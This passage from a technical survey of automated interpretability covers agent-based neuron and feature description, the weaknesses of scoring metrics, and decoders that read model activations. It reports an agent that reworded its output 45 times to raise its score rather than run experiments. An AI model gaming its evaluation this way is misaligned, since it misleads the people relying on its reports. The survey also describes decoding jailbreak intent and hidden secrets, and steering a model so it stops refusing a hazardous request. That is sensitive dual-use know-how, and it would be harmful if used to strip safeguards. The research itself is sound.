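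Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) also study features that are better described by their outputs than by their inputs. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are of this type, and say that every automated method they tried described them wrongly. One of these features predicts a next token related to applications. A human expert worked this out, while Delphi described patterns in the preceding text. Delphi doesn't give its explainer the list of tokens a feature promotes, so the explainer couldn't have found the better description.

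### From describing to experimenting

So far, people or fixed programs have decided what evidence the explainer gets. The explainer can then confuse two things that tend to occur together. Parkhamchuk and Payne describe a feature that seemed to respond to the word "video". Their agent tested this by writing sentences about music videos, and the feature didn't fire. The feature responds to recorded evidence, and texts about recorded evidence often mention videos. More examples of the strongest activations might never have shown which of the two the feature responds to.

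Some fixed procedures test a description on newly written text. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023) had a language model summarize the phrases that most strongly activate a unit and write new text to match the summary. They then measured whether the unit responded more to this text than to unrelated text. Atkinson and Feucht report that the method recovered 88% of the descriptions when tested on artificial units whose correct descriptions were known. The method used the measurement only as a score, whereas an interpretability agent uses it to decide what to try next. The agent proposes a hypothesis, designs an input on which the hypothesis could fail, runs the subject model on that input, reads the activation, and revises the hypothesis.

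The Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent (MAIA), which Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an early system of this kind. It studies networks that process images. A researcher asks a question such as what neuron 42 responds to, and GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, answers it by writing programs that call a set of tools:

| Tool | What it provides |
|---|---|
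| Dataset exemplars | The existing images that activate the neuron most |
| Text to image | A new image made from a written prompt |
| Image editing | A copy of an image with one thing changed |
| Image description | An account of an image by a separate copy of GPT-4V |
| Experiment log | A record of past results, which the agent sees in later steps |

Suppose the images that most activate a neuron all show dogs on grass. The agent can't tell from these images alone whether the neuron responds to the dogs or the grass. It can edit the dog out, or generate a dog on snow, and check which change stops the neuron from activating.

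The MAIA team compared its descriptions with those from MILAN, an earlier single-step method, and from people who had the same tools as MAIA. For each description, a new copy of GPT-4 wrote seven image prompts that should activate the neuron and seven unrelated ones, so the three descriptions of each neuron produced 42 prompts. Another copy of GPT-4 then used each description to pick the seven prompts most likely to activate the neuron and the seven least likely. If the description is good, the neuron should respond strongly to images generated from the first group and weakly to those from the second.

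This test measures prediction, and nobody has the correct description of a real neuron to compare with. The team therefore also built synthetic neurons and chose what each one responds to. Human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions of these neurons to MILAN's, and slightly preferred them to the human descriptions. This is good evidence that the loop can find a rule when one exists, but weaker evidence about real neurons, which may not follow a rule that anyone would have thought of.

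In a more practical experiment, MAIA picked out neurons that identified a dog's breed regardless of the background. A simple classifier that used only those neurons did better on new images than one that used all the neurons.

### How much the loop adds

*NeuronScope* (2026) later applied agents to language models. It uses several agents to separate the functions of a polysemantic neuron and revise the description of each function based on the neuron's activations. On three open models, its descriptions predicted activations better than descriptions written in a single pass.

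The most detailed comparison is for InterpAgent, the system described in Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026). It combines a loop that looks for features worth explaining with another that explains them. It was built mainly for SAE features of the Gemma 2 models.

The explaining loop starts with an ordinary one-shot label. The agent writes 12 texts on which the feature should fire if the label is right and 12 similar texts on which it shouldn't, and runs the subject model on all of them. It then scores the label on seven measures, including how well a judge model can use it to recognize activating texts, how far apart the two groups' activations are, and how coherent the judge finds the label. The agent looks at where the label did worst and proposes new ones. If two labels with different meanings do about equally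 well, it reports both and flags the feature as polysemantic.

For one feature, the one-shot label was about expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. After revision, the top hypotheses all mentioned informal French, which was absent from the first label. For another feature, the agent could not decide whether it was about code and equations or scientific terminology, and flagged the uncertainty.

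Marin-Llobet and Ferrando gave the agent up to four rounds of revision and then ranked all the versions by their average position on the seven measures. Some revised version came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. The breakdown for the largest run with each model shows how often each version came first:

| Model | Features | One-shot label | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
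|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,500 | 39.1% | 9.1% | 17.6% | 16.2% | 18.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 200 | 20.5% | 24.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 23.3% |

These gains are less impressive than they look, because one label competes with four revisions. If the five were ranked at random, a revision would still come first 80% of the time, which is about what Gemini and Claude achieved. With GPT-4o mini, the original label came first more often than any single revision did. The 80% is only a rough benchmark, since revisions of the same label often resemble each other and so aren't four independent attempts. But Choi and colleagues had already shown that extra attempts raise the best score without any experiments. To show that experiments help, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando would need to give the one-shot method five attempts too.

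Parkhamchuk and Payne compared their own agent with Delphi and found that it scored no higher. The agent could search for activating texts of different strengths, write positive and negative examples, try to disprove its own hypothesis, and steer the model. On 27 features, its descriptions averaged 81.6% on three automatic scores, against 83.8% for Delphi. Descriptions by human experts averaged only 67.6%, although the experts had taken more care to cover weak activations and effects on the output. This suggests that the scores are an imperfect measure of quality, so the agent's descriptions may have been better than Delphi's despite the similar scores. For one feature, Delphi's label was about the preposition "on", while the agent correctly identified nouns related to television.

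According to its records, the agent in one run tested four theories in five rounds, then reworded the result 45 times for a 2% higher score without doing any more experiments. In several other runs, it reached a correct description and then replaced it with a worse one. It seldom used steering, the tool that would have revealed output features, because what it learned that way did not raise its score. A simple script that tried several ways of writing a description and kept the highest-scoring one, as Transluce's method does, beat both the agent and Delphi. These results suggest that an agent that sees its score while working may learn more about the scoring than about the feature.

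Experiments are also expensive. The figures below come from different years and explainers, so only the orders of magnitude are comparable:

| System | Cost per feature or neuron | Cost per million |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues, one description | $0.0002 | $200 |
| Choi and colleagues, best of 25, for both poles of the neuron | $0.046 | $46,000 |
| Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent | $0.39 to $1.70 | $390,000 to $1.7 million |

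At these prices, it makes sense to use an agent only on the features that matter for some question. InterpAgent's other loop tries to find those features. If a user asks for features related to Spanish, for example, the agent runs Spanish and other prompts through the subject model, records every feature's activations, and tests whether each feature is more active on the Spanish prompts. Unlike the salmon study, it corrects for the number of tests. A judge model then screens the candidates, and only 0.2% to 4% pass.

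Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also asked the agent for a feature related to explosives. When they steered a small Gemma model strongly against the feature it found, the model stopped refusing a hazardous request. It still refused an unrelated illicit request and answered harmless ones normally. This links the feature to refusal, but they tested only a few prompts.

### Goodfire's neuron descriptions

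The strongest results for neurons so far come from Tigges and colleagues, who published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* on November 10, 2026. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs and uses only a few of them on any token. As in Llama, each neuron's activation is the product of two factors and can be positive or negative.

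Tigges and colleagues first tested which activations matter. When they ablated the weakest 92.2% on each run of the model, the loss rose by only 2.9%, so they concentrated on strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of each neuron's range. These activations account for most of a neuron's influence on the rest of the model, and descriptions of them turned out to be the most precise.

Tigges and colleagues also changed what the description is about. They traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped texts by the similarity of these connections rather than by topic. They call each group a mode. Two texts on different topics can belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same job in both. Most neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode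 for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

Research agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions in plain language. To test a description, the team gave it to a judge model, which used it for three tasks.

In the detection task, the judge read a passage and predicted whether the neuron would fire. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. So the descriptions do identify the right general area. But random text is an easy comparison. For the Colorado neuron, a description as loose as "American states" might do nearly as well, because few random passages mention any state. Accuracy can also be misleading when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it fires in 100 of 10,000 passages and that the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It will catch 95 of the 100, but it will also flag 495 of the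 other 9,900. The share of flagged passages in which the neuron really fires is then

95 / (95 + 495) = 0.16

Someone who wanted to use the description to find such passages in a large body of text would mostly find false alarms.

The simulation task is more demanding. The team switched a neuron off, which makes the subject model's predictions worse, and then filled in the activations that the judge predicted from the description, token by token. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. If L is the loss, the measure has the form

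recovered share = (L with neuron off − L with simulated activations) / (L with neuron off − lowest attainable L)

Bills and colleagues considered this type of test the best, but mostly used correlation because it took less compute. The test counts an error only to the extent that it affects what the subject model writes. However, the 73% is a share of a ceiling that may be lower than the full damage. If switching a neuron off raises the loss by 10 units, again an invented number, and at most 8 can be restored, then 73% means 5.84 units, or 58% of the total. The result also covers only strong activations and the damage from switching off one neuron. If someone replaced thousands of neurons with simulations at once, the errors could add up.

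For the last task, the judge wrote text designed to activate the neuron. Some of this text produced stronger activations than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A description that only summarized examples from the corpus might not have made this possible, so the result is good evidence that the description names something that drives the neuron. It isn't evidence that the description is complete, because a text about Colorado would activate the Colorado neuron just as much if the description left out tornadoes. Exceeding the corpus's strongest activation may also be easier than it sounds, since text written for that purpose can contain far more of the trigger than ordinary prose does.

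These figures can't be compared directly with the 1.7% from 2023, so they don't show that neurons have become readable. The 1.7% is the share of neurons that passed a threshold, while 95% and 73% measure how well descriptions perform. The subject model, the explainer and the range of activations also differ. However, descriptions of strong activations now clearly support predictions that the older ones mostly didn't.

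testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, praises the work but notes that nobody outside the leading labs can tell whether the techniques apply to their unpublished architectures. The reply also recalls why people wanted interpretability in the first place, which was partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations that nobody had thought to test. A high score on ordinary text offers limited reassurance there. OpenAI warned in 2023 that its descriptions only record a correlation, and that even those with high scores could do very poorly on texts unlike the ones they came from.

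## How is such a description scored, and what do the scores miss?

Most scores measure how well a judge model can predict when a unit (a neuron or a feature) will fire, given the description but not the unit's activations. But the score also depends on what the judge has to predict and which passages the researcher chooses for the test.

### Four kinds of score

In simulation, which OpenAI introduced in 2023, the judge predicts the unit's activation on every token. Let a be the real activation on a token and p the predicted one, with averages ā and p̄ over all the test passages. The score is the correlation between the two:

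r = Σ (a − ā)(p − p̄) / √( Σ (a − ā)² × Σ (p − p̄)² )

A score (r) of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activations, and a score near 0 means the predictions don't track the activations. The score doesn't depend on the predictions' scale, so doubling every prediction leaves it unchanged.

Detection is easier. The judge reads whole passages and decides whether the unit fires anywhere in each one. Researchers often report balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 0.5:

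balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of firing passages accepted + share of silent passages rejected)

In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage carry marks, and the judge decides whether the marks are on tokens that excite the unit. Suppose that a unit fires on the word "the" in legal texts and that its description is just "the word 'the'". The description would do well on fuzzing, since the marks in the firing passages are all on "the". It would do badly on detection because almost every English passage contains that word. Paulo and colleagues, who introduced both tests, therefore recommend using them together. They also compared costs and checked the scores against people's ratings of 81 descriptions:

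| Score | What the judge predicts | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Activation on every token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Whether the unit fires in a passage | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Whether the right tokens carry marks | $676 | 0.69 |

The raters judged how well a description fitted particular passages. Their ratings don't show how many other passages it would fit equally well, so they are a weak check on descriptions that are too broad.

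These three scores all concern what makes a unit fire. Paulo and colleagues also proposed an intervention score, which concerns its effect on the output. They steer the subject model with the feature and have a language model estimate how probable the description is, given the steered text and given ordinary text:

S = average log P(description | steered text) − average log P(description | ordinary text)

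If steering raises this probability from 1% to 4%, for example, S is log 4, or about 1.4. Very strong steering can make a model repeat one word, which is easy to describe whatever the feature does. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at equal strength, measured by how far the steering shifts the model's next-token probabilities. The score measures something about the features, since features from a trained SAE scored higher than features from an SAE with random weights, and real descriptions scored higher than randomly assigned ones.

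### How the choice of passages changes the score

As with Goodfire's detection test, a description of a rarely active neuron can score well and still pick out mostly false alarms. Suppose a neuron fires on 100 of 10,000 passages, and its description matches 90 of these and 5% of the rest. On a balanced test, with as many firing passages as silent ones, the description's accuracy is (0.90 + 0.95) / 2, or 92.5%. But across all 10,000 passages, the description picks out 585, and the neuron fires on only 90 of them, or 15%. A balanced test with 100 passages of each kind doesn't show this because it includes only 100 of the 9,900 silent passages, and so only about five false alarms. If each activation counts as either on or off, the same description's correlation with the neuron also falls, from 0.85 on the balanced sample to 0.36 on all 10,000 passages.

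Someone who knows how often the neuron fires can correct for this, but only with a large sample of silent passages. If the judge makes no false alarms on 100 of them, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, the judge would make 297 false alarms for this neuron, and the neuron would fire on only 23% of the passages the judge picked.

OpenAI's simulation test used even fewer passages, typically five on which the neuron fired most strongly and five random ones. Atkinson and Feucht note that the scores looked more encouraging on such "top-and-random" samples. EleutherAI points out that these samples favour descriptions that are too broad. If a neuron fires on "stop" only in certain contexts, a judge that predicts activity on every "stop" can get a high correlation, because the test contains few passages where "stop" appears and the neuron doesn't fire.

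*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* works out how easily such an error escapes. Suppose that a neuron fires only on "2000" but the description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the description covers is wrong. If one passage in 10,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵ ≈ 0.0005

so about 1,999 times out of 2,000 the test will not expose the mistake.

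To see how common such mistakes were, Huang and colleagues audited 300 of GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. To find false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put each one in a sentence. To find false negatives, they searched a large corpus for tokens on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the description covered them. They measured two things:

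precision = share of the cases covered by the description on which the neuron fires

recall = share of the cases on which the neuron fires that the description covers

The descriptions' precision averaged 0.64 and their recall 0.50. A neuron labelled "years, specifically four-digit years" fired on "1959" but not on "2003", and also fired in a sentence about revamping a website. Within this group, the simulation score was almost uncorrelated with the descriptions' accuracy (−0.1), although all the scores fell in a narrow range at the top.

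The 0.64 is not directly comparable with the 15% above because Huang and colleagues tested each description on examples written for it, not on passages in their natural proportions. The audit also concerns descriptions GPT-4 wrote in 2023, and newer ones such as Goodfire's may be better. But the audit also found vague wording, which no choice of passages will fix. More than 30% of the descriptions in OpenAI's full set contain the phrase "related to". Given "mentions of pizza and related food items", two judges could disagree about whether pasta counts and give the same description different scores. Huang and colleagues suggest writing explanations in a more precise language, such as a programming language, but then people would need training to read them.

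### Would the same feature get the same score again?

Even if the sampling method stays the same, the score depends on which passages happen to come up. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much this matters for SAEs on two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They scored roughly 100 to 270 features per experiment and repeated the scoring after changing one thing at a time. They then calculated

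reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

A value of 1 means that each feature gets the same score every time. Near 0, the differences between features are mostly noise, and an estimate can even fall slightly below 0. In each cell, the Pythia result comes first and the Apertus result second:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
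|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Explainer model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Simulation and detection scores were stable when only the wording changed. Fuzzing scores were not, although fuzzing had agreed best with people's ratings in Paulo's comparison. Under simulation and detection, a new draw of passages reordered the features almost completely. A feature in the top ten on one draw was hardly more likely than chance to be in the top ten on another. Averages over many features hide this reordering. On Pythia, for example, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections.

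Some of the variation between collections may be real, because a feature for programming code will behave differently on Wikipedia. That can't explain the variation between draws from the same collection. Van der Ben and colleagues used only 320,000 tokens (10,000 passages of 32 tokens each), compared with Paulo's 10 million. Rare features would have had few activating passages to draw from, so a larger run might be less noisy.

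The differences between SAE designs, which researchers most want to measure, were smaller than this noise. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance in scores and the SAE design for less than 7%. Van der Ben and colleagues propose that anyone comparing designs repeat the scoring on several draws. They would distrust a score with a reliability below 0.5, or a list of top features whose overlap between draws is less than twice what chance predicts. They also want papers to report the text collection, the sampling method, the number of draws and the explainer. These precautions are easy to take, but they address only consistency, and scores can be perfectly consistent yet wrong if every draw contains the same flaw.

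### Which scores notice a bad description?

One such flaw is a formula that doesn't penalize errors in one direction. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with a neuron that fires on pets. The test has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires on the dogs and the cat. Besides precision and recall, they calculate intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pictures where the description fits and the neuron fires, divided by the number where at least one of these is true:

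| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a neuron responds to pets, the description "animal" scores as well as "pet" on recall alone, because it covers every input that activates the neuron. "Dog" and "cat" score as well as "pet" on precision alone, because they cover only inputs that activate it. Researchers measure recall when they show people the examples that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether the description fits. Oikarinen and colleagues call this perhaps the most common test.

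They turned this into two sanity checks. Each begins with the correct labels for a neuron, meaning a list of the inputs that its description really covers. The missing labels test deletes half of them at random, as if the description were too narrow. The extra labels test adds wrong ones at random until there are twice as many, as if it were too broad. A useful score should fall both times. Oikarinen and colleagues tried 18 scoring formulas on neurons and similar units in image and language models, and counted how often each score fell by at least 0.001:

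| Score | Fell when labels were missing | Fell when there were extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation, top-and-random passages | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, ordinary sample | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% |

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen firing passage gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen silent one. F1 combines precision and recall, and AUPRC summarizes precision across levels of recall. To pass, a formula had to score more than 90% on both tests and on a matching pair of tests with idealized neurons. Only five of the 18 formulas passed. They are the last four in the table and cosine similarity, though its value also depends heavily on a neuron's average activation.

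The failures mostly come from rare concepts. If a neuron fires on 10 of 10,000 passages, a perfect description labels exactly those 10 as positive. Doubling the number of positive labels adds 10 false positives among the 9,990 passages where the neuron doesn't fire. Precision falls from 1 to 0.5, but balanced accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.9995, too little to register in the test. This is a serious weakness in the standard method, because SAE features are designed to fire rarely and researchers usually report detection as balanced accuracy or AUC.

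Correlation passes on an ordinary sample but fails on a top-and-random one, which again shows how much sampling matters. Oikarinen and colleagues confirmed this on neurons whose function they already knew, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for one category. They measured how well each formula ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Correlation scored 0.88 with ordinary sampling, the highest of any formula, but only 0.66 with top-and-random sampling.

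Tests on newly written text or newly generated images, like MAIA's, have the opposite bias. An image made from the prompt "dog" shows whether the neuron fires on dogs, but the test doesn't record every other concept in the image, so it favours descriptions that are too narrow.

Oikarinen and colleagues say that passing both checks is a minimum requirement. The errors they test are random, while a real explainer's errors follow a pattern, but they got nearly identical results when they replaced the random extra labels with real broader categories. The bigger obstacle is the amount of text a judge would have to read. If a feature fires on one in 10,000 ordinary passages, the judge would have to read about a million to find 100 on which it fires, which is why people use balanced samples.

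### High scores without the description, or without a trained network

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) tested whether a simple rule could score as well as a judge without using the description. If it could, a judge's high score wouldn't be enough to show that the description helped. The paper mainly used stored fuzzing tests from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features and their descriptions. A typical test has 20 passages on which the feature fires and five on which it doesn't.

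The software behind these tests marks tokens differently in passages where the feature fires and passages where it is silent. In firing passages, it marks only tokens that reach at least 30% of the peak activation. In silent passages, it bases the number of marks on how many tokens are active at all in the firing passages, which is usually a higher number. Silent passages therefore average 3.6 marks and firing passages 1.9. On 500 features of GPT-2 small, a rule that only counts marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions.

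That rule works only if the number of marks in the silent passages is known in advance. Chen also devised a version that derives this number from the unlabelled test. On 500 new features, it scored 0.902, and the language models scored 0.844. On a small set of tests for a Gemma model, the comparison was inconclusive.

Chen found a similar giveaway in Neuronpedia's stored passages, where the strongest activation falls on the middle token 91.3% of the time. Predicting activity only on that token gives an average simulation score of 0.73. Chen also found that the current version of Delphi marks the same position in every silent passage.

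As far as Chen could tell, the language models mostly did not exploit any of this. When Chen gave both kinds of passage the same pattern of marks, the counting rule dropped to chance, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001. Gemini 2.0 Flash, however, accepted firing passages 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark, though some of those passages may have been harder. The old scores are therefore not necessarily too high, but a judge could have achieved them without a good description. This matters more if someone trains a model on the tests. A small model that Chen trained without descriptions got 83% of the score of one trained with them.

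Chen would count a score as evidence for a description only if it beats every such rule, and only if the advantage disappears when the judge gets a shuffled description. On new passages cut at random positions, a commercial model called Jev reached an average correlation of 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the standard is attainable. Chen recommends four changes:

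- Report the best rule that ignores the description next to every score.
- Cut passages at random positions, and keep the marker that tells the model where a text begins. When Chen left it out, the activations barely resembled the stored ones.
- Give silent passages the same pattern of marks as firing ones.
- Report how much of a simulation score comes from predicting activations within a passage, since a judge can also earn credit just by telling active passages from inactive ones.

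The changes remove the giveaways that Chen found, but other tests may contain different ones. It is also unclear whether the giveaways affected published rankings of features. Chen tested for this and found no sign of it, but the same test also detected nothing in 200 trials in which Chen had planted a giveaway.

A description can also be accurate and score well, yet describe something the network never learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on four versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters: the trained models, the same models before training, and two versions with random weights, one of which kept the trained model's word vectors. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise for every token, so a repeated word gave the model a different input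 each time. Llama 3.1 70B described and scored 100 features from each SAE.

In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Random versions did noticeably worse only in the smaller models. The scores probably overlapped because random weights still keep different words distinct, as with the sentiment probe that worked on an untrained BERT. An SAE can therefore find a feature that fires on "papers". The description "the word 'papers'" predicts that feature's activations very well, so its high score is correct even though training didn't produce the feature.

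To tell the two cases apart, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. If q is the share of the activity that falls on a given token, the spread is the entropy

H = − Σ q log₂ q

A feature that fires on only one token has entropy H = 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has H = 3. H rose in the later layers of the trained models, where features become more abstract, but stayed lower in the random models. Only the trained model had features that fired on many different tokens and still got good descriptions. An average score doesn't reveal this difference, so Heap and colleagues recommend reporting random networks as a baseline and developing better measures of abstractness. Entropy is a crude measure, since a feature that fires on many unrelated tokens also scores high. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing in trained networks,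 but their comparison means that a good average score is no evidence that an SAE has found anything the network learned.

### When good tests disagree

A description may predict activations well and still be useless for changing what the model does. Huang and colleagues tested this with activation patching. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If a group of neurons encodes the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001".

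Huang and colleagues ran tests of this kind on neurons that GPT-4 had described as responding to numbers, verbs, times or places. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had no more effect than neurons chosen at random. Numbers were the exception, but the effect was still modest. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect, so GPT-4's descriptions were a poor guide to which neurons mattered. Patching a single neuron did not change the answer in any task, partly because the network spreads such information across many neurons.

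The two kinds of score can even be inversely related. In Paulo's experiments, features with lower fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. Gemma's reputation feature, for example, had a detection score of only 0.6.

It would be a mistake to conclude that one of the scores must be wrong. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show how reasonable tests can rank the same explanations differently. They study a different kind of explanation, which identifies the parts of an input that mattered for a model's decision. In their example, an input has four parts and the model gives it a score of 20. Removing the parts one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations assign different importance to the parts:

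| | Explanation A | Explanation B | Explanation C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance given to parts 1 to 4 | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2, 1, 4, 3 |
| Average squared error in predicting the four drops (lower is better) | 0 | 25.5 | 28 |
| Model's score with only the top two parts (higher is better) | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Fall in score without the top two parts (higher is better) | 14 | 15 | 19 |

Explanation A perfectly predicts the effect of removing each part. B names the pair that best supports the decision on its own, and C names the pair whose removal does the most damage. Each explanation scores best on a different test because the parts work in combination. Part 1 matters most when the other three are present, but the model scores only 1 with parts 1 and 2 alone.

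Shanklin and colleagues argue that calling an explanation "faithful" means it makes a true claim about the model, but doesn't specify what that claim is. Evaluators have to choose which cases to compare, what counts as success in each, and how to combine the results, and they should justify these choices by what the explanation is for. The same applies to descriptions of neurons and features. The label "reputation" could mean that a feature fires on texts about reputation or that it makes the model write about reputation. Someone who wants to find such texts in a large collection needs high precision, measured on texts at their natural frequencies, while someone who wants to steer the model needs a high intervention score.

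Even a clear purpose may not settle every choice. Shanklin and colleagues examined a method for producing the reasons that US lenders must give when they refuse credit. That purpose gave them good reason to compare the applicant with someone who was only just approved, but it didn't settle how to divide an effect between two factors that produce it only together. Any score that tests neurons one at a time has the same problem when the behaviour depends on several of them at once.

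## Can a model be trained to put another model's activations into words?

The descriptions scored so far each cover one unit across all the texts on which it fires. Someone investigating a single strange reply instead wants to know what the subject model was representing at a particular token of that conversation. With SAE features, the investigator has to look up the label of every feature active at that token, work out what the labels mean together, and hope that the SAE's dictionary contains the right concepts. A more direct approach is to train a language model to take the activation as input and write about it. But that model is as opaque as the one it describes. Nobody can trace its sentences back to parts of the activation, and like any language model, it can make things up.

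### Learning from questions with known answers

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained a decoder, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. To get questions with known answers, they used conversations in which the assistant followed given instructions, such as to talk like a pirate. They recorded the subject model's activations, inserted them into the decoder and added a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" The instructions supply the right answer, so training can adjust the decoder's weights to minimize

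loss = − Σ log P(next token of the right answer | activations, question, answer so far)

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, kept this format but used more varied training data, about a million examples in all. They added yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether its sentiment is positive, and a task in which the decoder sees the activations from a few tokens and predicts the tokens just before or after them. The second task needs no labels, so any text will do. Each oracle starts as a copy of the subject model. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens, and after the second layer the team adds an activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

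h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

This discards the length of v and keeps its direction, so activations from different layers arrive at the same scale.

The team tested the oracles on secrets that the text didn't contain. In one test, they used 20 models that other researchers had fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. Although the oracle's training had included no fine-tuned models, it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On instructions hidden in an encoded string, the oracle scored 59% and the earlier method 52%. For one of the three kinds of secret, however, having the model complete a user's message beginning "The secret is" worked better than the oracle, and this method needs no activations. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that the oracle often guesses wrong and that, because it wasn't trained to express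 uncertainty, it gives an answer even when it has little evidence.

### Answers that pass through a list of concepts

Transluce's version makes the decoder's answers easier to check. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, put an encoder between the subject model and the decoder. For each token's activation a, it computes

a′ = W₂ TopK(W₁ a + b)

The matrix W₁ measures how strongly each of 32,768 concepts is present, TopK keeps the 16 strongest, and W₂ turns them back into a vector. The decoder receives only this vector and the question. Because the encoder doesn't receive the question, it has to pick concepts that are useful for many questions.

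The team first trains the encoder and decoder together on 48-token passages of web text. The subject model reads the first 32 tokens, the encoder compresses its activations on the middle 16, and the decoder predicts the last 16. The team then freezes the encoder and trains the decoder on questions about what the subject model assumes about a user.

One test used jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous instructions. The team asked the decoder what the assistant was thinking about, using only activations from the prompt. When the request was disguised as part of a dream, the decoder mentioned the harmful action 50% of the time, while a LatentQA decoder and the subject model each did so less than 30% of the time. The encoder's short list can also omit relevant information, since removing the encoder more than tripled the score for another type of jailbreak.

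When the decoder gives a surprising answer, a researcher can look at the concepts behind it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct usually cites the user's safety when it refuses a harmful request, but in about half the cases the decoder attributed the refusal to legal liability. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the top concepts had a label that mentions legal contexts. This is weak evidence because the same label also covers full stops and "references to future events". A second example is more convincing. Llama often says that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and the decoder mentioned dates and times in about 30% of such comparisons. Meng and colleagues had already found in 2024 that suppressing neurons for dates corrects the error.

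### Reading the activation or guessing the text?

A decoder can give a right answer without revealing anything about the subject model. If an activation preserves the input text, the decoder can recover the text and answer from that, a problem called text inversion. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on questions from earlier work, such as the currency of a country named in the text. A LatentQA-style decoder for Llama averaged 64%, the same as an ordinary copy of Llama that saw the text but no activations.

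They then taught a subject model facts about invented people, so that the answers were in its weights but not in the text. The decoder gave the right country 72% of the time when the facts fitted stereotypes about the names, but only 3% of the time when the team shuffled the facts between people. When they instead taught invented facts to the decoder and not to the subject model, the decoder still gave those facts as answers in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the type of fact, so it was evidently drawing on its own knowledge.

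Karvonen and colleagues ran a version of the shuffled test on oracles that had received their broader training. The oracles for open models got about 14% right, against 5% for an untrained model, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%. So the answers do contain some knowledge from the subject model's weights. But most answers were wrong, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists text inversion among the reasons these systems are hard to evaluate.

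### How a natural language autoencoder works

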